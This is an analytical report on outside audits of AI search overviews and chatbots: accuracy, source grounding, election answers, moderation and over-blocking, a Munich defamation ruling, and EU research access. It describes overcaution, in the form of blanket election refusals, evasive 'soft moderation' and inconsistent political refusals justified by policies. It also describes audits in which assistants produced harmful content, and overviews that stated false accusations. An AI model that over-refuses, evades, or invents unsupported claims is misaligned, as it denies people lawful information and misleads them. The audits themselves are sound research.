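The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often Google's AI overviews are right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions OpenAI created to test language models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article as reprinted in The Star, reports that 85 per cent of the answers were correct in October and 91 per cent in February.

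Oumi also found that the linked pages did not fully support 37 per cent of the correct answers in October and 56 per cent in February. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rates gives the share of all answers that were correct but not fully supported.

| Type of answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the linked pages | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
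| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers became more accurate, but the share that a reader could confirm by following the links fell from 54 to 40 per cent. One possible reason is that Gemini 3 learned more facts in training and adds them to overviews even when the retrieved pages don't mention them. Oumi's figures can't show whether this happened.

Some wrong answers came with good sources. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. In another case, the sources were poor, and the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years.

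### Objections to the test

Google told the newspaper that the study "has serious holes". One of its complaints was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Such errors could make the measured accuracy too low or too high. If 3 per cent of SimpleQA's answers were wrong and the overviews were right on all of those questions, the true accuracy in February would be 94 per cent instead of 91. If the overviews had repeated SimpleQA's mistakes, it would be 88. These errors are unlikely to explain the improvement since October, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times. They also have little to do with whether the linked pages support an answer.

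Google's stronger objection is that the test doesn't reflect what people search for. Many people use Google to find a website, compare products or get advice, and a test of museum dates is a poor measure of how well overviews handle those searches. The rate of wrong answers in everyday use could be lower than 9 per cent, because many questions are easier than the test's, or higher, because advice is easier to get partly wrong. Google could settle the matter by publishing results for a sample of real searches. It has published a test in which Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28 per cent of the time, and it says overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

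The newspaper itself raised a further problem, which is that Oumi used AI to grade the answers. An AI grader can make mistakes, but comparing a short answer with a key is fairly easy. If the true accuracy were 92 per cent and the grader misjudged 2 per cent of both right and wrong answers, it would report

0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.903,

or about 90 per cent. Deciding whether several web pages fully support an answer is harder, so grading errors could affect the 56 per cent more than the 91 per cent. Random variation matters less. With 4,326 questions, the margin of error for the accuracy figure is less than one percentage point, and although a repeated search can produce a different answer, such differences largely average out.

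A benchmark of this kind also misses deliberate manipulation. The BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google repeated the claim in answer to a search. Google said that its spam protections also cover its AI features and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". People may not search for hot-dog-eating journalists, but a business could use the same trick to get itself recommended for a service they do search for.

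### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The article's most striking figure is Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. A calculation of this kind has three parts:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The article gives an error rate of about one in ten but doesn't give the share of searches that show an overview. At Oumi's February error rate of 9 per cent, the estimated number of wrong overviews depends heavily on that share.

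| Searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million |
| 20% | 114 million | 10 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million |

The last row uses the rate Xu and colleagues measured for trending searches. At that rate, the estimate should be millions an hour, not tens of millions. The total reaches 10 million an hour only if at least 19.5 per cent of searches produce an overview. That is possible, since trending searches are not typical of all searches, but it hasn't been shown. The calculation also applies an error rate from SimpleQA questions to every kind of overview. Google pointed out this weakness.

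### Checking overviews claim by claim

Google wrote in 2024 that it had built overviews to show only information that is "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues tested whether the cited pages support the overviews' claims. They had the AI model Grok 4.1 Fast split each overview into single-fact claims, then compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model judged 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

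| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page explicitly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11 per cent of claims that the team counted as failures. In one "incorrect" case, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In an "omitted" case, an overview named a website as selling tickets for the Coachella festival. That claim may be true, but none of the cited pages mentioned the site.

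The failures are unevenly spread across overviews. An overview contains about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11 per cent chance of failing, only about 22 per cent of overviews would have no failures, but 41.9 per cent had none. Another 64 overviews had no supported claims.

Some of the failures probably come from the method. The team couldn't read posts on social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video could look unsupported. Nearly 60 per cent of the claims marked "incorrect" or "omitted" appeared in overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all these claims, the failure rate would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 per cent. Weather pages also change quickly, so an overview might give the right temperature, but the cited page would show a new one by the time the crawler read it. This is why only 48 per cent of claims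 in the climate category, which consists mostly of weather searches, passed the check. Health had the highest pass rate, at 94.8 per cent.

Two people checked 100 of the AI's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 in the three failure categories. This is encouraging, but with only 20 verdicts per label, a label with no mistakes could still have an error rate as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for policy violations. The study shows that overviews usually follow their sources but don't show "only" information that those sources support.

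### Two answers on the same page

The claim about featured snippets is easier to examine when an AI Overview and a snippet both answer the same search. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined such searches about baby care and pregnancy. The researchers entered 1,508 questions from a public collection of real Bing searches into Google from New York on 8 and 9 April 2025. Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of the questions, snippets for 32.5 per cent, and both for 322 questions.

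Three people compared these pairs of answers and found that 32.3 per cent were inconsistent. In 1.8 per cent of pairs the answers were directly opposite, in 18.7 per cent the numbers conflicted, and in 11.8 per cent there were other conflicts, such as different conditions for when something is safe. For readers who look only at the highlighted text in each box, 40.7 per cent of pairs were inconsistent. One pair gave conflicting advice about eating feta during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage.

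Google's claim of equal accuracy could still be true. If one answer in each inconsistent pair were wrong and the mistakes were split evenly between the two features, each would be wrong in about 16 per cent of these searches. The researchers didn't check which answer was right. Some pairs may contain two acceptable answers, for example if health authorities recommend slightly different ages for starting solid food.

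The type of question made a large difference. For questions beginning with "when", 57.4 per cent of pairs had conflicting numbers. Adding an opinion to the question seemed to matter less. The researchers rewrote 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. For the 118 questions where all three forms produced an overview, the tone of the question had no statistically significant effect on the tone of the answer, although the result was fairly close to the threshold (p = 0.08).

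Hu and colleagues also found evidence that Google's safeguards withhold some of its worst answers. The code of some results pages contained finished overviews that Google had hidden from users. Of these 157 overviews, 16 per cent had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1 per cent of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also agreed with the featured snippet less than half as often as the visible ones did. But only 11 per cent of visible overviews, and 7 per cent of snippets, advised the reader to consult a health professional. Not every question about babies needs such advice, so these figures don't show how often it was missing when needed.

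### Election questions in two languages

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models from different vendors. They asked each model 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses. They published the results in September in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

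The headline accuracy figures cover only the 1,800 responses to ordinary voter questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?". Among these, 71 per cent of the English responses were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent of the Spanish ones. The other 600 responses were to leading questions built around false or misleading claims. The models rejected the claims in 91 per cent of the English responses and 89 per cent of the Spanish ones, a gap of only two percentage points.

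The summary describes the fall in accuracy from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish as a decline of "16 percent", but it is 16 percentage points, or about 23 per cent of the English figure. About 16 per cent of the English responses were correct but incomplete or unclear, and 12 per cent were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 18 per cent of the Spanish responses. Most of the language gap came from missing details, such as deadlines or the option of casting a provisional ballot, and such omissions can still prevent someone from voting.

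How a question was framed also affected what the models mentioned. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but in 2026 officials can verify the signature instead if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses explained the alternative. Of the 36 responses to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained what happens without it. A voter who didn't already know about the rule would therefore have been less likely to get the full explanation.

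The researchers asked each question once per model, language and state. This is enough to establish the overall language gap, because the average covers 900 responses in each language, but it is less reliable for ranking models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the ordinary questions in English, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 per cent. With 150 questions each, a gap of five points could easily be chance. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61 per cent, and its gap with GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance. However, Muse Spark's results aren't directly comparable with those of the other five models, because the team entered its questions by hand in Meta's consumer chatbot and reached the others through an API with web search switched on.

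de la Fuente and colleagues caution that, for those five models, the results may differ from what a voter would see in the consumer products. They also chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, which makes outdated answers more likely. In Arizona, every model except Gemini gave an old deadline for correcting a problem with a signature. The 71 per cent is therefore a result for difficult states and not an estimate for the whole country.

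### News answers in consumer assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested consumer assistants on the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent, and major accuracy problems affected 20 per cent.

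The 20 per cent figure is closer to what most people would call an error rate, though the 45 per cent is often the one they remember. An answer can report an event correctly and still fail because it credits the wrong broadcaster. The wrong credit matters to a news organisation whose name appears beside a claim it never made, but it may matter less to someone who only wanted to know who won an election. News is also difficult for assistants because the right answer can change within hours.

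### Why the rates can't be ranked

Each of the five headline figures measures something different, so their ranking is not good evidence that overviews are much more reliable than chatbots.

| Study | Products and questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | AI Overviews, short factual questions | A wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
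| Hu and colleagues | AI Overviews and snippets, baby care and pregnancy | A conflict between the two | 32% of pairs |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, English questions about voting | An answer that is not both accurate and complete | 29% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | Four assistants, news questions | At least one significant problem | 45% of answers |

The same answer can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a parent asks when a baby can start drinking cow's milk, and the assistant replies with 13 true statements, one of which isn't on any cited page. The answer also leaves out an important condition. Oumi's main measure would count it as correct. Xu and colleagues would record one failure in 13 claims, or 8 per cent. Hu and colleagues would find no problem unless a snippet beside the answer gave different advice. The whole answer would fail the ISD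 standard because it is incomplete.

Counting by claim rather than by answer can change a result greatly. Xu and colleagues found that 11 per cent of claims were unsupported, which sounds much better than Oumi's finding that 56 per cent of correct answers were ungrounded. But 58 per cent of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had at least one unsupported claim, so the two results are close when measured per answer, although the questions and methods differ.

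Comparisons within a study are safer because the questions and the scoring stay the same. Oumi's figures are good evidence that overviews improved on SimpleQA, and the ISD figures are good evidence that the models served Spanish speakers worse. None of the five studies shows how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. To find out, a tester would need to put a random sample of real questions to the consumer product and check the answers for truth and completeness.

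### The Munich ruling

A person or company that an assistant has falsely accused doesn't need to know the assistant's overall error rate. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It accused the company of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changing its name. Six days later, the same search produced a differently worded overview with similar accusations.

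Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and didn't mention the publisher. The article therefore didn't support the accusations, which the court also considered legally untrue. The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February, and Google directed them to an online form. They submitted the complaint again, but a search on 10 February still brought up a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked them for more information.

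On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts have normally held a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. But the Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable (LG München I, 2026).

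PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's main reasons. The overviews were in Google's own words, they contained claims that none of the sources made, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a legal remedy, since the publisher couldn't sue the law firm over an accusation the firm had never made. The court added that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it but can't easily check whether everything on those pages is true. The court also considered overviews less essential than ordinary search results, because people can find their way around the web without them.

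Google argued that users can see the links and know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly. The court replied that the chance to check a false statement doesn't normally free the person who made it from liability. It also pointed out that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

By the time of the judgment, a search for the publisher and "Betrugsmasche" brought up an overview warning users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court accepted that Google's answers had changed but still saw a risk that the accusations would return, because Google had not given a legally binding promise to stop and said it couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. Like the court, a careful tester would need more than a few good answers after a patch to conclude that an error won't return.

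The publishers won only in part. The court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because it didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false.

On 12 June, Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. It told CNA that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. Even if Google is right that nearly all its overviews are accurate, that wouldn't make these accusations true. The appeal could still succeed on the question of whether the statements are Google's own. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that in early June a Berlin court, in a different context, treated overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability.

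## Testing from outside what assistants block

A vendor can avoid a wrong or harmful answer by giving none, as Google did when it withheld overviews about liver tests. Outsiders who test such a block see only the refusal, not the answer the assistant would have given.

In the best-documented early case, the research group AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked chatbots in spring 2024 for campaign strategies for the European elections. Some replies recommended spreading disinformation. Google and Microsoft responded by making Gemini and Copilot refuse election questions. OpenAI did not comment. AI Forensics then tested how well the new blocks worked.

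### Matched questions about two elections

*Chatbots*, a July 2024 report for AI Forensics by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes a test of Copilot using 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the European election and half about the American one. Twenty questions in each half matched questions in the other half except for the election named. The team translated all 100 into nine more languages, had native speakers check the translations, and asked Copilot each version twice, for 2,000 queries in total. Copilot replaced every blocked answer with the same stock sentence, so a program could count the refusals without interpreting them.

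Copilot blocked 50 per cent of the queries about the European election and 54 per cent of those about the American one. The rates varied widely between languages.

| Language | European election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | 20% |

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), a later academic version of the work, gives slightly different averages, such as 93 per cent instead of 90 for English questions about the European election.

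Copilot blocked similar shares of the European and American twin questions on average, 55 and 53 per cent, but the shares differed widely within individual languages. In Italian it blocked 95 per cent of the European twins and only half of the American ones, while in Dutch it blocked 25 per cent of the European twins and 45 per cent of the American ones.

The team also tried different names for the same election. Copilot blocked 81 per cent of questions that used "European parliamentary" and 62 per cent of those that used "Euro". For the American election, the rate was 98 per cent with "US presidential" and 84 per cent with "US" alone. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

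The researchers typed another 100 questions into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, in five languages. Gemini refused 98 of them. The other two asked in German for the latest election news, and Gemini replied with a list of mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links. Copilot blocked an average of about 50 per cent of questions about the European election in the same five languages, so the choice of languages doesn't explain why Gemini blocked so much more.

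ChatGPT's web version had no added block on election questions and answered most of the ones it was asked. One answer stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although several do.

Like ChatGPT's filter on names, Gemini's block covered only the app. The app refused all ten original requests for campaign material. When the team sent the same requests through APIs to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models, none of the 110 responses was a refusal.

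### Copilot's block three months later

For AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, researchers tested whether Microsoft would improve its block after a complaint. They wrote 817 questions about three German state elections in September 2024 and collected nearly 600,000 responses from Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models. They reported the problems they found before the first two elections, on 1 September, and used the third, on 22 September, to see what had changed.

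Copilot's blocking rate rose from about 35 per cent in August to about 80 per cent. The researchers saw no change from the other companies. Because the retest covered a different election, Microsoft couldn't have passed it just by blocking the reported questions. Copilot refused most questions about how the election worked, but it still refused only 2 per cent on some topics involving parties or candidates. AlgorithmWatch considers it especially important to protect candidates because the models sometimes invented scandals about them.

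Stanusch and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they repeated 50 questions about the European election roughly three months after their July test. Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish. Microsoft had not announced a change, so they discovered it by chance.

Both results could be right. AlgorithmWatch asked in German about upcoming elections, while Stanusch and colleagues asked in other languages about one that was already over. Microsoft may have tightened the block for one election and relaxed it for another, or replaced the whole system between the two tests. Either way, a blocking rate can be out of date within weeks.

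The 2024 rates therefore don't show what these assistants do now. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 test of voting questions, about 99 per cent of the results were accurate, incomplete or wrong answers, which suggests that the current models seldom refuse such questions in English. But the institute tested Google's model through an API, where Google had no election block in 2024 either, so the test can't show whether the Gemini app still refuses them.

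### Whether the block was right

AI Forensics treated a high blocking rate as a success, because wrong information can mislead voters. But blocking can also keep voters from getting basic facts, such as the date of an election. To count over-blocking, an audit also needs questions that the assistant should answer.

Suppose two assistants each refuse 90 out of 100 questions about a national election. The first also refuses 3 out of 100 questions about electing a school council or a club treasurer, and the second refuses 60. Both have a blocking rate of 90 per cent on national election questions, but the second is much less useful.

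Even on the restricted subject, the value of a block depends on how accurate the withheld answers would have been. AlgorithmWatch found clear factual errors in about 5 to 10 per cent of the answers that Copilot did give. If the withheld answers would have been equally accurate, Copilot's refusal of 80 out of 100 questions blocked about 4 to 8 answers with clear errors and 72 to 76 without. The blocked questions may have been harder, in which case the block prevented more errors.

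Gemini's API gives a rough idea of the answers the app blocked. AlgorithmWatch found that 45 per cent of the API's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60 per cent before the third. If the app would have been wrong as often, its block prevented about as many wrong answers as right ones, which is a much stronger case for blocking than Copilot's figures provide. But the app might have done better than the API, because fewer than 6 per cent of the API's answers linked to a source.

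Over-blocking matters most when users request lawful political speech. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a model that cited its policies when it refused to write a flyer criticising one leader. The same model wrote such flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III without mentioning those policies. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary on the report, explains that the board uses "censorship-by-proxy" to mean that a restrictive government's limits on speech affect users in countries where the speech is legal.

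The matched requests are better evidence than the model's explanation. The Oversight Board warns that the explanations a model generates for its responses don't reliably show why it produced them, even when they sound plausible. An auditor should record the explanation but not treat it as the vendor's rule.

### Answers that avoid the question

Counting refusals works when an assistant refuses with a stock sentence, but it misses answers that leave out the sensitive part. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and checked for both refusals and omissions. A model typically either refused or left out key facts, and rarely did both, so counting only refusals would make some of the models look much more open than they were.

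In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) collected 40,800 responses from six models about 400 restricted and unrestricted books. The models refused to discuss restricted books only 0.07 per cent of the time, but they added warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often than for unrestricted books. Their responses about restricted books also mentioned sexual content much more often, so the warnings may reflect the books' content rather than their restricted status.

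*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, is the largest study of both refusals and evasive answers. The team drew on a list of 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages and collected over 700,000 responses from 15 models. They counted complete refusals as "hard moderation". "Soft moderation" included evasive or incomplete answers, long disclaimers, changes of subject and false information.

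Counting soft moderation as well as refusals makes Zulu, rather than German, look the most restricted language. The models refused 13.3 per cent of German prompts, the highest rate for any language, and gave soft-moderated answers to another 14.3 per cent. They refused about 9 per cent of Zulu prompts but gave soft-moderated answers to 24.9 per cent. The team suspects that models are overcautious in Zulu because their training data included little of it. A vague answer could also result from the model misinterpreting the Zulu prompt.

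The measured rate of soft moderation depends heavily on the method used to judge responses. Lipphardt and colleagues judged the same responses with two general language models and their own classifier. The language models labelled about 16 per cent of them as soft moderation, and the classifier labelled 54 per cent. In one disputed case, the prompt claimed that gay people are a burden on society, and the response argued against this. The researchers count it as soft moderation because the response did not engage with the user's view, but someone else could reasonably call it a direct answer.

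Two people reviewed more than 12,000 of the classifier's decisions and judged its detection of soft moderation accurate in 91 per cent of cases. The classifier therefore applies the team's definition fairly well, though the definition itself could still be wrong. Many of the training examples contrasted responses to provocative prompts with responses to harmless remarks, such as one about the weather, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise sensitive subjects rather than evasive answers. It can't be relying on the subject alone, because it flagged only 13 per cent of the responses from a model without safeguards.

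The study's comparisons between countries need similar care. The team connected through servers in 12 countries and found the highest moderation rate in Russia, at 33.0 per cent compared with an average of 29.8 per cent. The selection of models could explain the difference, because only three of the eight online models were available in Russia, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest moderation rate of all the models tested.

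A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its responses about German politics when the team connected from India, compared with about 35 per cent from Germany and about 29 per cent from Brazil. The team didn't repeat its queries to measure ordinary variation, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Lipphardt and colleagues also found that moderated responses arrived faster, in a median of 3.3 seconds instead of 6.0, and suggest that a filter may act early in the process. But these responses were also less than half as long, and shorter text takes less time to generate, so the speed is weak evidence of where the block happens. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team tested the online ones only through APIs.

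### Differences between products

To find out how much an API test can miss, the same group put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through both the APIs and the web apps (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Dual Standards*). GPT-4o, used as a judge, classed 18 per cent of each web app's responses as moderated, compared with 9 per cent for Gemini's API and 13 per cent for ChatGPT's. With only 100 statements, the difference for ChatGPT could easily be chance. The group's own classifier gave far higher rates, 82 per cent for the web apps and 58 per cent for the APIs, but it also found more moderation in the apps.

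A Canadian audit from May and June 2026, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), tested more recent products. Of 420 attempts to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, 145 (about 35 per cent) succeeded.

The rates behind that average differed greatly between assistants. Meta AI's app produced harmful content in 5 per cent of attempts, ChatGPT's in 38 per cent and Gemini's in 67 per cent. Through the APIs, the rates were 2 per cent for Claude Haiku and 62 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude's app also refused reliably. Meta had no public API at the time.

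Claude and Meta AI got similar results in different ways. Claude's model itself refused, so other products built on it should have much of the same protection. Meta relied on a classifier that stopped the conversation before the model could answer, an approach Steel and colleagues call effective but blunt.

ChatGPT's app did 24 points better than its API, which is harder to explain. The app mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, while the researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, so the gap could come from the app's filters, the choice of model or both. Gemini's app did slightly worse than its API, but the difference is only three attempts if each product had 60, as Claude Haiku did.

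The Gemini update mentioned earlier reduced some kinds of harmful answers and increased others. In a policy memo on the audit, Steel and colleagues report that the update left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged.

The audit counted missed blocks but not over-blocking, so it can't show how much Meta's blunt classifier hinders people with harmless questions. Steel and colleagues argue that competition already discourages over-blocking, because people leave a product that refuses too much, whereas a vendor may never learn that a dangerous answer harmed someone. Their argument is convincing for obvious refusals but less so for evasive answers, since users may not realise that anything is missing.

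### Crisis questions from children's accounts

For some questions, a refusal is a failure. A child who describes a mental health crisis needs to know where to find help, so a tester has to check what the assistant offers when it doesn't answer.

In 2026, Common Sense Media tested Google Search on accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. For each AI feature, it identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral. AI Overviews provided a crisis line or referral for 58 per cent of them, missing about 90, and AI Mode did so for 77 per cent, missing about 49. The rates varied with the subject.

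| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |

AI Overviews also recognised explicit statements about suicide more often than indirect ones, at 71 per cent compared with about half. AI Mode gave a crisis line or medical referral in 96 per cent of cases involving suicidal thoughts. It probably did better partly because it made more use of earlier messages in the session. Common Sense Media takes the gap between the two products as a sign that Google already has safer technology it could use in AI Overviews.

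Sometimes Google showed no AI answer. Common Sense Media accepts that this can be the right choice for a sensitive search, especially when Google shows its usual box of crisis resources. But when a tester told AI Mode that they felt like a burden to their family, it returned only a list of links, two of them to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. This response would pass a test that checked only whether the AI answer was blocked.

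Referrals can also fail. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that has been disconnected since 2023, so testers have to check that the phone numbers work.

Common Sense Media wants Google to err on the side of offering help, because a crisis line does no harm to someone who doesn't need it. Over-blocking is therefore less of a concern here than with election questions, as long as the assistant adds the referral to a useful answer rather than withholding the answer. But unneeded warnings can do harm in other contexts, as the overviews about being alone with an African showed.

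### What outsiders can't see

Vendors rarely publish their blocking rules. To infer them, Romano and colleagues removed election-related words from a refused question one at a time until the chatbot answered. This suggested which words triggered the block, but not whether the vendor used a word list or a classifier that weighted those words heavily.

Vendors have some good reasons to keep their detailed rules secret. A published list of blocked terms would show people how to avoid the block, and a list of names like the one in ChatGPT's old filter could reveal who had complained to the company. These reasons are much weaker for the list of restricted subjects, the blocking rate in each language or the date of a change, because that information would help an auditor far more than someone trying to get around the block.

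Consumer products are also difficult to test at scale. *Dual Standards* had to enter 200 prompts by hand because the websites did not accept its automated queries. AlgorithmWatch could automate its tests of Copilot's app but not of Gemini's or ChatGPT's. A company's terms of use may also forbid automated collection, so a researcher who gets past the technical barriers could still lose their account or face a legal claim.

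Some products have no API, and even with one, a large test can be expensive. The NDSS study cost €5,104, and Lipphardt and colleagues would have liked to ask each question five times, which would have cost several times as much.

Unannounced changes to an assistant affect every testing method. To detect them, an auditor can repeat a small set of questions each week, including some unpublished ones. Unpublished prompts could also show whether the changes Google says it made after Common Sense Media's tests helped with prompts other than those reported.

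### Access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request some of the missing information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, their operators must assess and reduce risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights, pay for a yearly outside audit, and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's global annual revenue.

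On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission classified as a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts.

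The rules may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties on data access, audits and risk assessment apply to its search function, and that many questions will be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the company. One such question is whether a researcher could ask for data about refusals when ChatGPT hadn't searched the web. Stanusch and colleagues also point out that the Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. A chatbot that withholds its own answer doesn't clearly fit that definition.

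Microsoft built Copilot into Bing, which has been subject to the strictest rules since 2023. Stanusch and colleagues consider Gemini's status less clear because its web address is separate from Google Search's. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises companies whose AI assistants have web search and many EU users to prepare for the same designation as ChatGPT.

Legal access doesn't guarantee that researchers will get the data they need to audit blocking. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company can ask for a researcher's data request to be changed if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security. A vendor could use this to withhold its detailed blocking rules, although overall blocking rates would be harder to withhold on those grounds.

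AlgorithmWatch ran into a more practical problem with the usage data Microsoft supplied. The data included a few thousand queries probably related to the elections, from the four days around each one. But the researchers had little chance to ask for more after seeing this first set, and describe having mostly "one shot" to request the right data. If a first set shows that Copilot blocks fewer questions in German than in English, researchers need a second set to find out whether the questions it failed to block share a subject, a wording or a date.
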